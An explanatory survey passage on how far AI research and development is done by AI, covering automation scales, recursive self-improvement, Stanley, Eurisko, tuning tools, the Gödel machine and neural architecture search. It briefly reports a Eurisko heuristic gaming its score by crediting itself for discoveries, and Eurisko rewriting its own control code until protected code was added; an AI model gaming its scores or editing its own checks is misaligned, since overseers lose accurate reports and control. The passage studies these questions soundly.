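# How much of AI development is done by AI: from the 2000s to 2026

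## What it means for AI to help build AI

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work of producing a better AI system: choosing research directions, designing methods, writing code, preparing data, running experiments and judging results. In the 2000s, people wrote AI software almost entirely by hand. Today, the companies with the most capable models use them to build the next ones, and experts disagree about how significant this is. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop on the subject held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to the paper, some observers see the practice as the early stage of a loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster, while others consider it about as dramatic as the move from paper to spreadsheets.

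To judge between those views, you need to know what the work consists of, what it means for AI to have "done" part of it, and what a given number measures.

### How an AI system is made

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the program repeatedly makes predictions on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. A company that makes a chatbot first trains a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing (pre-training), then trains it further on narrower material to make it useful and well behaved (post-training), and then runs it for customers (inference). Computers do the arithmetic in this process, and AI may or may not take over the human work around it.

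Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) attempts to list that labour task by task. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and O\*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. Economists use O\*NET to study automation, but its entries are far too broad for this purpose. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI split a task whenever it thought AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times.

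The tasks fall into six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the list, names as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at spotting mistakes in long calculations. The six kinds of work might then look like this:

- Decide: the team chooses to spend next month's computing time on this problem and not on making the model cheaper to run.
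- Design: a researcher plans an experiment with two copies of a small model, one of which gets new practice problems while everything else stays equal.
- Build: an engineer writes the code that generates the practice problems and checks the answers.
- Run: someone starts the training on a cluster of chips and watches for trouble.
- Analyze: the researcher works out whether the model has really improved, or whether some test questions had slipped into the practice set.
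- Communicate: the researcher writes a memo, from which the team decides whether to repeat the training at full scale.

The memo leads to another decision, and the cycle starts again.

Other writers divide the work into broader categories. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Often the work is divided only into engineering and research, or into the jobs of research engineer and research scientist. Everyone counts writing code and keeping runs going as engineering, and choosing hypotheses as research, but analysis can fall under either. Toner and colleagues list analysing results among the engineers' tasks but interpreting unexpected results among the scientists', so the meaning of a claim that AI has taken over "the engineering" depends on what the speaker counts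 as engineering.

All these lists leave out raising money, hiring people and buying chips, though companies can't train models without them. The lists also describe how people work now. Epoch AI, which compiled its list from literature and brainstorming, points out that AI systems might not need to write memos to each other, and that future systems could make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

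### Learning, design tools and self-direction

"The machine programmed itself" can mean several things, and some of them are old.

One is learning. Take a program that reads handwritten digits. People collect labelled images, lay out a network and choose a loss function *L*, a formula that turns the program's errors into a single number. Write θ for the parameters. The standard rule for training then repeats one small step a great many times:

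θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ)

Here the gradient, ∇*L*(θ), is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The program moves the parameters the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the step size η. The program finds the final values of θ, but people wrote the rule, the loss function and the layout, and chose the data. If learning alone counted as AI building AI, every learning program would qualify, and it would be meaningless to ask how much has changed since the 2000s.

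A design tool takes over some of the choices that learning leaves to people. Let λ stand for the step size, the number of layers and whatever else an engineer would otherwise set by hand, and let Λ be the menu of values that the engineer allows. The tool trains the network under many different λ, measures each trained network on images it kept out of training, and keeps the winner:

λ\* = the λ in Λ with the lowest *L*held-out(θ(λ))

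where θ(λ) means the parameters that training arrives at under λ. Engineers call this automated machine learning, or AutoML, and they call it neural architecture search when λ describes the layout of the network. Such a tool can turn up a layout that no person would have drawn. People still wrote the menu and the score, though, and the tool has no way to conclude that the menu lacks the thing that matters or that reading digits was the wrong project.

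A system is self-directed when it also decides which problem to work on, what would count as success and when to give up. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and work through a task in many steps, fall between a design tool and a self-directed system. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a ladder of seniority that helps to place them. A junior employee gets a task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as working out why the network slows down under heavy load, and finds the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. An agent on the middle rung can try any method it can generate, without being limited to a fixed menu Λ, which is a real step beyond AutoML, but a person still sets the goal.

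When someone announces that AI designed a chip or an algorithm, it is useful to ask who set the goal, who decided how to score the results, and how wide a range of options the AI could choose from.

### Six levels of automation

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5 according to how far AI carries it out. One subcategory covers monitoring training runs and restoring them when they go wrong. A failed run is a good test case because repairing it takes many separate steps. A large run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If the loss has been falling steadily, then shoots up and stays up, someone has to notice, find the cause (corrupted data, a faulty chip, too large a step size), choose a remedy, go back to a copy of the parameters saved before the problem began, restart, and check that the run stays healthy. Chan and colleagues call monitoring large runs particularly tricky because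 it relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions.

| Level | Epoch AI's rating | What the AI does in the repair | What the engineer still does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything, from reading the logs to the restart |
| 1 | Marginal | Explains an error message the engineer would otherwise have looked up | Everything, in the same way as before |
| 2 | Assists | Finds the point where the loss jumped and drafts a script to inspect the data around it | Picks the causes to check, reviews every line, does most of the repair |
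| 3 | Collaborates | Carries out whole parts of the search on instruction, such as testing the chips one by one | Says what to try next, puts the findings together, picks the remedy |
| 4 | Leads | Takes the request "find out why the run failed and fix it", traces the cause, tests a remedy and prepares the restart | Watches, corrects a wrong turn, approves the restart |
| 5 | Autonomous | Notices the failure, repairs the run and restarts it | Little or nothing; may read about it in the morning |

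The biggest change on this scale is probably from level 3 to level 4, where the AI, rather than the engineer, plans the repair. This change may not be visible in the code, because the AI may have typed every line of the repair at levels 2, 3 and 4.

Each level applies to a task, not to a model or a company. The same model could lead the repair of failed runs but contribute almost nothing to deciding which runs to start. The scale also doesn't distinguish careful approval at level 4 from approval without real scrutiny, which is a much weaker safeguard. Epoch AI describes its own ratings as quite subjective. Anthropic's index of its own R&D still uses the scale, with the levels labeled AL0 to AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

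### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds a better successor, which then does the same. The process is "full" when no human directs it.

Usage of the term varies. Anthropic reserves it for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Ghaffary's September 2026 Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes it more loosely as AI that improves itself "with little to no help from humans". AI at level 4 on every task, with people approving each step, would come close to Ghaffary's description. Anthropic's definition requires level 5 on every task involved in building a successor, including deciding what to build.

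The degree of automation matters because a person who must still do one step in each generation of AI limits how soon the next can follow, and might also notice when a step has gone wrong. Toner and colleagues warn that as automation increases, people will understand and control less of the process and have less time to respond to what it produces. The extreme case is the "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1964 phrase for rapidly accelerating progress once machines design better machines.

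However, AI could speed up AI R&D substantially while people still do part of the work, so showing that the work isn't fully automated doesn't rule out a large speed-up. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that the reasoning in a risk report from Anthropic missed this possibility.

### Share of code, share of tasks, speed of progress

Companies and journalists often quote a single number for how much of AI development is done by AI. These numbers measure at least three different quantities, and each can rise while the others stay the same.

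The share of code written by AI is the number of lines AI wrote divided by all the lines a team added to its software. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week, then gets coding agents that add 9,000 lines a week of small tools and clean-up that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now writes 90% of the code, though the people write as much as before. The share would also be 90% if the agents instead wrote 900 of the original 1,000 lines. It doesn't measure the code's quality or indicate who decided the code should be written.

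The share of tasks is the fraction of tasks on a list that AI carries out at a stated level. It comes closer to what most people want to know, but it depends on how the list divides the work. If AI already writes the code, splitting "write the code" into ten entries raises the automated share even though the work hasn't changed. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them avoids this problem, but those hours shift as soon as AI takes over a task. Chan and colleagues, for instance, expect that people might spend more of their time verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly.

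The speed of progress is how much better AI systems get in a year. One partial measure is how much less computation a developer needs this year than last to bring a model to the same training loss. Automation is only one cause of progress. A company that doubles its stock of chips may advance faster without automating anything. Extensive automation may also leave a company advancing no faster than before if the remaining problems are harder. For this reason, Chan and colleagues propose separate metrics for the extent of automation and for its effects.

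Uplift is how much faster or more productive people are with AI tools than without them. It connects the share of work done by AI to the speed of progress. If coding takes up a fifth of a researcher's week and AI does all of it without using any of the researcher's time, the researcher gets through the same work at most 1.25 times as fast. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the overall gain. Even that gain may not carry through to the final system if the experiments then have to wait for chips.

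### Which evidence answers which question

The papers and software of the 2000s provide a baseline, showing what people wrote by hand and which choices tools already made for them. Published results of automated design show how good a result a search can reach once people have chosen the options and how to score them. They are a poor guide to how often such searches work, since researchers have little reason to publish searches that found nothing. A harder test is whether engineers kept the automated design in a system they depend on. Evidence for this comes from production, for example in chip design or in kernels (small, heavily used programs that each perform one operation on an AI chip).

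The cleanest way to measure uplift is a trial in which programmers do randomly assigned tasks with AI and the rest without it. Asking staff how much faster they feel is much cheaper but gives much weaker evidence. METR has found it difficult to get estimates from such surveys that match the true size of the effect.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, measure what AI could do in research. Toner and colleagues count them as leading indicators because a capability exists before anyone adopts it. Anyone with access to the tasks can also repeat the measurement. But test makers prefer tasks with a clear specification and a checkable answer, and much of the work under "decide" has neither. When Toner and colleagues wrote, they knew of no benchmark for proposing research ideas or setting research strategy.

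Company records show how AI is used on real projects, but they lag behind what the models can do, and outsiders see only what a company chooses to release. They are still the only direct evidence of the share of code AI writes and the share of tasks it does inside the companies where the answer matters most.

Economists use models to study whether partly automating AI development leads to further automation, because tests and records don't show this. The models combine research effort, computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and their conclusions depend heavily on a few quantities that nobody has measured well. Measures of overall progress can show whether AI systems are improving faster than they used to, but an acceleration could come from more chips, money or researchers as easily as from AI.

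## The historical record: how AI software was written in the 2000s

Writing AI software in the 2000s involved several jobs, and computers were already doing some of them while people did the rest by hand.

Writers of the period mostly assumed that humans would program AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, discusses AI as something that programmers build. In the same year, the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky debated online whether generally intelligent AI would be able to improve its own capabilities. Yudkowsky argued that improvement would take off once a system passed some threshold. None of this shows how anyone worked at the time, and a particular system is better evidence of that.

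### Stanley, a car that drove itself

Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg, won the 2005 Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the first race, in 2004, no vehicle got past 5% of the course. In 2005, 23 vehicles started and five finished, and Stanley was the fastest at just under seven hours. In *Stanley*, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) describe the software in enough detail to examine where each part came from. They write that the team's Software Group "developed all software".

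About 30 modules ran in parallel during the race, and much of what they did was engineering that someone had worked out on paper. Take steering. Let *x* be the distance between the front wheels and the planned path, *u* the car's speed, ψ the direction of the path relative to the direction of the car, and *k* a constant that controls how sharply the car corrects itself. The basic rule turned the wheels by the angle

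ψ + arctan(*kx*/*u*)

When the car is on the path, *x* is zero and the wheels point along the path. If the car drifts, the second term steers it back, more gently at high speed. Thrun and colleagues show that a small error then shrinks roughly as e^(−*kt*), where *t* is time. They added corrections for delays and slipping tyres. People who knew control theory came up with the rule themselves, without using a program to search for it.

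Obstacle detection combined a rule that people designed with numbers that a program found. Five lasers on the roof scanned the ground ahead. In the simplest version of the software, two nearby laser points that differed in height by more than 15 cm meant an obstacle. That version was unusable: an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimate of its own tilt could put a phantom wall across the road, and the software marked 12.6% of known drivable ground as blocked. The researchers plotted the errors and saw that they grew with the time between the two laser readings. So they wrote a new test, under which the software marks an obstacle only if

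*P*(|*Z*₁ − *Z*₂| > δ) > α

Here *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the heights of the two points, δ is the height threshold, and α is the probability threshold the result must exceed. The longer the time between the readings, the more uncertainty the software allows for in the height difference.

The team used a program to choose δ, α and the numbers describing how the error drifts. First, a person drove the car over clear ground only. The software labelled the strip the car had covered as drivable, and a strip on either side, at a distance the team set by hand, as obstacle. The tuning program then changed one parameter at a time by a fixed step, kept the change if the map matched the labels better, and halved the step when no change helped. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground marked as blocked fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. This drop combines the effects of the new obstacle test and the tuning,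 so we can't tell from it how much the tuning contributed.

This is a design tool on a very small scale. People wrote the rule and the score, and a program picked the values.

Stanley's camera software also learned during the race. The lasers detected obstacles up to about 22 m away, which was enough for 25 mph, but the team thought the car would need to reach 35 mph. To extend the range, the software took a patch of ground that the lasers had found clear, located it in the camera image, and used its pixel colours as examples of drivable ground. It could then recognise similar ground as far as 70 m away. In one test, when the car moved from pavement to grass, the software adapted in less than a second.

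People had chosen the model for this (a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clusters of colours) and the rules for adding and discarding clusters. They had also decided that the camera could slow the car down but never steer it. They tried another learning method, found that neither was clearly better, and kept the one that needed no examples of bad ground. The learning may well have won Stanley the race. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera software Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, possibly finishing behind Sandstorm, a robot from Carnegie Mellon University.

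The team spent much of the preceding year finding and fixing faults. It measured progress by the average distance between failures that required a human driver to step in. That distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, and the last 418 miles before the qualifying event had no such failures. A separate Testing Group ran the trials. The team also abandoned a radar system that had worked well in tests, because its device driver kept stalling a computer and large obstacles seemed unlikely on the fast stretches.

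The ratings below are only an illustration. They apply Epoch AI's scale, from 0 (AI not used) to 5 (AI works on its own), to what Thrun and colleagues describe. Epoch AI has not rated Stanley.

| Kind of work | Level | Who or what did it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide | 0 | People treated the race as a software problem, dropped the radar and froze the code ahead of the race |
| Design | 0 | People devised the steering rule, the obstacle test and the colour model |
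| Build | 0 for code, about 3 for some settings | People wrote the modules; programs set the obstacle parameters and fitted two speed parameters to a human's driving |
| Run | 0 | People collected the driving data and supervised the tests; ordinary software logged and replayed them |
| Analyze | 0, or 1 during tuning | People diagnosed the failures; the tuning program scored its own candidate settings |
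| Communicate | 0 | People reported the results and agreed what to do next |

The 3 in the table is arguably too high, since the tuning program only made small changes and kept the ones that helped. But the term "AI" was used fairly broadly at the time. *A Personal Account of the Development of Stanley* (Thrun, 2006) counts probabilistic inference, machine learning and computer vision among the AI methods in the car. Under a stricter definition, every entry in the table would be 0. The car made all its own driving decisions on race day, even though it had contributed almost nothing to its own development.

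Stanley alone can't represent a decade of AI. A vehicle that could kill someone probably got more engineering and testing than a program for sorting email. But Thrun and colleagues say that the overall structure of Stanley's software followed common practice for autonomous vehicles, and they present its "pervasive" machine learning as one of the reasons it won. If anything, then, Stanley used more automation than was usual in its field.

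### Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules of thumb

The best-known exception to programming by hand, Eurisko, is older than Stanley. Lenat conceived the program in 1976 and described it in *EURISKO* in 1983. Its predecessor, AM, invented mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. This worked because a small change to the Lisp code for one mathematical idea often produces the code for another. As AM continued, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its changes produced more and more junk. Lenat thought it needed new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. In Eurisko, he stored heuristics in the same form as any other concept, so that one heuristic could alter another.

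Eurisko had a heuristic that an operation with many successes is worth generalising. When the program applied this to another heuristic, H12, it replaced an AND in H12's conditions with an OR. The new version passed its first check far more often but was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each rule a limited chance of being followed, recorded how each performed, and eventually kept two, one in modified form.

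For years Eurisko's attempts to modify its own heuristics mostly failed, because each heuristic was a long block of Lisp that a random edit was likely to break. Lenat gradually split the heuristics into dozens of small labelled parts, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Edits then started to produce sensible results. So Eurisko's ability to modify itself depended on a great deal of human work on how to write its rules.

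Eurisko became famous for playing Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and supplied a plausible starting fleet. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. It simulated some 10,000 battles, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. Most human players brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured with many small missiles, plus a tiny ship that was practically impossible to hit. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

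Lenat put the credit for the wins at "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and said that neither could have won alone. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he went through Eurisko's output, deleting heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. The LessWrong post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suggests that even 40% may be too high, because Lenat was promoting his software, and that Eurisko was mainly a tool for tedious calculations. That is a guess about Lenat's motive from someone who admits to knowing nothing about the game, but the 60/40 split is also only an estimate, made by the person with the most to gain. The wins are solid evidence that the collaboration worked, but they reveal little about how much Eurisko contributed.

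Eurisko tried to improve itself, with poor results. Lenat had stored the program's control code where the program could change it, and he reports that the changes "always resulted in bugs". Eurisko also swapped one Lisp function for a faster one in parts of its own code, which usually broke something and occasionally helped. One heuristic reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually had to put a small amount of code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it.

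The gains didn't compound either. In about 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, Eurisko produced 200 concepts that Lenat found interesting, but no powerful new heuristics specific to the subject. He suggested that mathematicians had already searched the area too thoroughly, or that he had represented it too rigidly. He had hoped that better heuristics would lead to still better ones, but progress levelled off and depended on people supplying new knowledge and new ways to represent it. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

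### Programs that tuned other programs

By the 2000s, less ambitious forms of automation had become ordinary tools. Multiplying two large matrices, for instance, is much faster if the program cuts them into blocks that fit in the processor's cache, a small and very fast memory. The best block size varies from chip to chip, and engineers used to work it out for each chip themselves. ATLAS (Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software), which R. Clint Whaley and Jack Dongarra introduced in 1998, automated this work during installation. It generated many versions of the multiplication code with different block sizes and loop arrangements, timed them on the user's machine, and kept the fastest.

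Matteo Frigo and Steven Johnson did something similar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with FFTW, a library for computing the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies. A program can split a long transform into shorter ones in many ways, and FFTW timed several of them before choosing one. Another program generated the code for the short transforms. In *A Fast Fourier Transform Compiler* (1999), Frigo reported that this generator had produced some algorithms new to the field.

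MATLAB, a programming environment popular with engineers and AI researchers, incorporated both libraries around 2000. As a result, many people who thought their software was entirely handwritten were running code that a program had generated or selected. But ATLAS only rearranged the standard method of multiplying matrices and did not search for a different one, and FFTW could only combine the kinds of steps its programmers had supplied. Neither library used the results of one installation to improve the next.

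NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) automated a choice more central to AI, the layout of a neural network. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen described it in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002). NEAT starts with a population of simple networks, whose inputs connect directly to their outputs, and scores each one on a task. It then makes altered copies of the better networks. An alteration can change the strength of a connection, add a connection, or insert a new unit into an existing connection.

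Two further ideas made this work. NEAT numbers each structural change when it first appears, so that it can match up parts with a common origin when it combines two networks. It also makes networks compete mainly with similar networks, because a new structure usually performs badly until its connection strengths have adjusted.

NEAT did well on tasks such as balancing two poles on a moving cart, for which a small network is enough. People still chose the inputs, the outputs, the scoring method and the permitted changes. Every candidate network also needed its own trial, which takes little computing power for a simulated cart but would have taken far too much for a network with millions of parameters.

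The clearest case of a program doing better than human experts comes from SAT solvers. These programs search for a way to make a logical formula true, and engineers use them to check chips and software for errors. A solver may have dozens of settings that affect its speed. Even twenty settings with five values each would allow about 95 trillion combinations, too many to try them all.

ParamILS, by Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and colleagues, starts with the default settings and changes one at a time, keeping a change if it makes the solver faster on a set of sample problems. When no single change helps, it alters several settings at random and resumes the search from there. In *Boosting Verification by Automatic Tuning of Decision Procedures* (2007), Hutter, Domagoj Babić and colleagues compared automatic tuning of one solver with extensive tuning by hand. With the automatic settings, the solver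 was on average 4.5 times as fast on hardware problems and 500 times as fast on software problems. A few problems that were extremely slow under the hand-tuned settings can greatly raise an average like the 500, but the result strongly suggests that experts did not tune such programs better than a search could.

SATzilla, from an overlapping group at the University of British Columbia, automated the choice of solver without changing the solvers themselves. It measured features of a new formula, predicted how long each solver would take, and ran the one with the shortest predicted time. It won three gold medals in the 2007 SAT Competition, but people had written the solvers it used, and neither SATzilla nor ParamILS could write a new one.

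### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which was meant to have no such limits. It is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with some ordinary method for solving problems, which people supply, and a second program that searches for proofs. People also supply axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment as far as they know it, and the goal. Write *u* for the total reward the machine can expect from now on. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite for which it can prove that

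*u*(make this rewrite now) > *u*(keep searching for now)

If it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite and carries on as the new program.

The right-hand side of the inequality, the value of continuing to search, includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so a proof of the inequality also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available to it, provided its axioms are consistent and correctly describe the situation.

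The Gödel machine remained a design because its requirement for proof was so hard to meet. Someone would have to write a formal description of a real computer and its surroundings detailed enough to support proofs about future reward. There are also so many possible proofs that the machine could search for an impractically long time without finding a useful one. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would have to pass up some good rewrites even with unlimited time. Much later, the Darwin Gödel Machine dropped the requirement for proof and tested its changes instead.

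Eurisko could change itself without proving anything, and it often broke. The Gödel machine avoided this problem in theory, but nobody could get it to make a useful change. Neither gave programmers of the 2000s a practical way to hand over the design of AI to software.

### How much of the work was by hand

In the 2000s, people chose the problems, invented the methods and wrote almost all of the software. The narrow exceptions were generated code inside numerical libraries and small networks laid out by evolutionary search. Tuning was partly automated. Programs set Stanley's obstacle parameters, chose the block sizes in ATLAS and configured SAT solvers better than experts did.

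It is much harder to say how common automatic tuning was. Researchers publish tuning methods that work, and rarely describe the time they spent trying values by hand. Someone who wrote a ten-line script to test a hundred step sizes might not have mentioned it. Papers also describe the finished system and leave out most of the labour. Thrun and colleagues give the miles that Stanley drove, but not how many hours people spent on coding and tuning, or how much of the code came from existing packages or from tools that fill in routine code. They do mention one borrowed component, a communication toolkit from Carnegie Mellon.

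The Stanley team kept its code under version control, which records successive changes to a program. Such records could show how often people revised each part, but not the experiments that nobody saved, or whether a person or a script chose a number in the code.

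## Published results of automated design: settings, network structures and learning rules

From about 2010, researchers let software choose larger and larger parts of a neural network's design, first its settings, then its structure, and eventually its learning rule. In all of this work, people set the goal and decided how results were scored. Until researchers began using language models in this work, people also specified the options the software could choose from.

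### Settings

Hyperparameters are settings that training does not change, such as the step size. According to the 2011 paper *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, choosing them had been "the job of humans", who do well when only a few trials are possible. Once clusters and graphics chips (GPUs) made it practical to run many trials, software began to find better settings than people did, much as ParamILS had for SAT solvers.

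The simplest automatic method was grid search, in which an engineer lists a few values for each setting and a program tries every combination. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that picking combinations at random usually works better.

Suppose you can afford nine trials to tune two settings, the step size and a penalty on large parameters, and only the step size matters. A 3 × 3 grid tests three step sizes, three times each. Nine random trials test nine different step sizes. If the good step sizes fill a tenth of the range, somewhere you can't predict, the chance that at least one random trial lands among them is

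1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61

The grid succeeds only about a third of the time. If you add two more settings that don't matter, the grid needs 81 trials but still tests only three step sizes.

Bergstra and Bengio tuned seven settings of real networks on eight image-sorting tasks, and 8 random trials did as well as or better than earlier grid searches that averaged 100 trials. Only one to four settings mattered much on any one task. The step size always mattered, but the other important settings varied from task to task, so nobody could have chosen the right grid in advance. Random search did less well against human judgment. On a harder type of network with 32 settings, which researchers had tuned with a mix of grids and expert choices, random search matched their results on four of seven tasks, beat them on one and did worse on two.

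Random search learns nothing from its earlier trials. Bayesian optimization does: after each trial, the program fits a statistical model that gives a predicted error μ and an uncertainty σ for every combination it hasn't tried. It then tries the combination with the highest expected improvement,

EI = σ[γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)], where γ = (lowest error so far − μ)/σ

Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, and Φ is the area under it to the left of γ. Suppose the lowest error so far is 18%. Combination A has a predicted error of 17.5% with an uncertainty of 0.5 points, and combination B has 19% with an uncertainty of 4 points. The expected improvement is 0.54 points for A and 1.15 for B. The program tries B because, although B will probably be worse than the current best, it has a fair chance of being much better.

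*Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) reports a test of automated tuning on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. An expert had carefully tuned a network to an error of 18%, which matched the best published result. A program retuned nine of the network's settings and reduced the error to 14.98%, with a step size about a hundredth of the expert's. That is a big gain from settings alone, but the comparison is with only one expert, who also designed the network's layout.

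### Network structures

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, automated the layout too. They worked at Google Brain, and their system used one neural network, the controller, to design others:

1. The controller writes a description of a new network, one choice at a time. For each layer it picks the height and width of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64 in the first experiments) and which earlier layers feed into it.
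2. The system builds that network and trains it with 50 passes through 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.
3. It measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images. The reward *R* is the best accuracy from the last five passes, cubed.
4. It updates the controller so that choices that led to above-average rewards become more likely.

The difficulty is in step 4. Ordinary training follows a gradient, but there is no gradient that runs from a network's final accuracy back to a choice such as "use 36 filters". Zoph and Le used a rule called REINFORCE, which needs only the rewards:

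θ ← θ + α · (1/*m*) Σₖ Σₜ ∇log *P*(*a*ₜ | earlier choices; θ) · (*R*ₖ − *b*)

Here θ stands for the controller's parameters, α is the step size, *m* is the number of networks in the batch, and *a*ₜ is the *t*-th choice in the description of network *k*. The baseline *b* is a running average of earlier results. If *b* is 0.62 and two networks reach accuracies of 90% and 80%, their rewards are 0.73 and 0.51. The update makes the first network's choices more likely and the second's less likely, by about the same amount.

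The system trained 12,800 networks in all, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the time as two weeks, which comes to roughly 270,000 GPU-hours.

The best layout had 39 layers and an error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which cut the error to 3.65%. The closest human design, DenseNet, had an error of 3.74%, and a newer version had 3.46%, using a parameter-saving technique that Zoph and Le had left out. So the search roughly matched the best human designers, though people helped by adding the filters and deciding where to put the two pooling layers, which shrink the image.

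Automated design did better on language. Zoph and Le had the controller design a recurrent cell, the unit that a network of the time applied to each word in turn while carrying a memory forward. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, which was 3.6 lower than the previous best. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Zoph and Le also put the cell into Google's translation system without retuning anything, and translations improved slightly.

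Training every candidate on large photographs would have taken far too much computation, so Zoph, Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues searched for small blocks on CIFAR-10 and stacked copies of them into a bigger network, NASNet, which they described in 2017. The controller could change the inside of two types of block, and people decided how to stack them. NASNet classified 82.7% of images correctly on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, which was 1.2 percentage points better than the best human design.

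In 2018, Esteban Real and colleagues searched the same set of possible networks as NASNet but replaced the controller with evolution. Their program copied a good network, changed one operation or connection in its blocks, trained the copy, and removed the oldest network from the population. Removing the oldest network instead of the worst meant that none could survive indefinitely on one lucky score. An enlarged version of the winner, AmoebaNet, reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet.

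### How much did the search contribute?

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, questioned how much the search algorithms in these systems contributed to their results. They ran random search on the same two tests, CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank, and found that it was competitive with leading search methods. They also reviewed the field's publications in top conferences and found that none could be exactly reproduced. Most reported only the best network found, presumably from a single run, so readers couldn't tell whether a result came from a good method or from luck.

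Defenders of architecture search could point, as a partial answer, to Zoph and Le's own comparison with random search on the language task. The controller's best network was better than random search's best, and the average of its top networks was much better. Li and Talwalkar's result doesn't contradict this, because they tested later methods that used much less compute. A program that picks layouts at random, trains them and keeps the best is also still a form of automation. But if random choices from a set of options do nearly as well as learned ones, most of the credit belongs to whoever chose those options.

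The more serious problem is that a search can only find designs within the range of options people give it. Zoph and Le's search for a language cell had about 6 × 10¹⁶ possibilities, all of them recurrent cells. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, also mostly at Google, introduced the Transformer, which drops recurrence and lets each piece of text draw directly on all the others through a mechanism called attention. Transformers have dominated language modelling ever since, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but Zoph and Le's search could not have found one with any amount of computing power.

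### Learning rules

One response was to have the search choose from operations so basic that they hardly favoured any known design. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Real and others at Google, started with empty programs and simple mathematical operations. An evolutionary search could change every instruction for how a program set itself up, made predictions and learned from errors. At intervals, the search kept the programs that scored best on small tasks.

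Almost all such programs are useless, but evolution still found neural networks trained by gradient descent, which people had taken decades to develop. When the researchers started it from an existing algorithm instead, it adapted the algorithm to the task. When a program needed to avoid memorising its examples, evolution produced something like dropout, a known technique that switches off parts of a network at random. When a program needed to learn quickly, it produced a step size that shrank over time. These rediscoveries are impressive, but engineers already had all of these techniques.

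Lion did. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, narrowed the search to the rule that updates a network's parameters during training. Their program could rewrite that rule, while people fixed the networks and the tasks used to score it. They also simplified what came out. With *g* for the current gradient and *m* for a running average of past gradients, Lion is

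θ ← θ − η[sign(β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*) + λθ]

*m* ← β₂*m* + (1 − β₂)*g*

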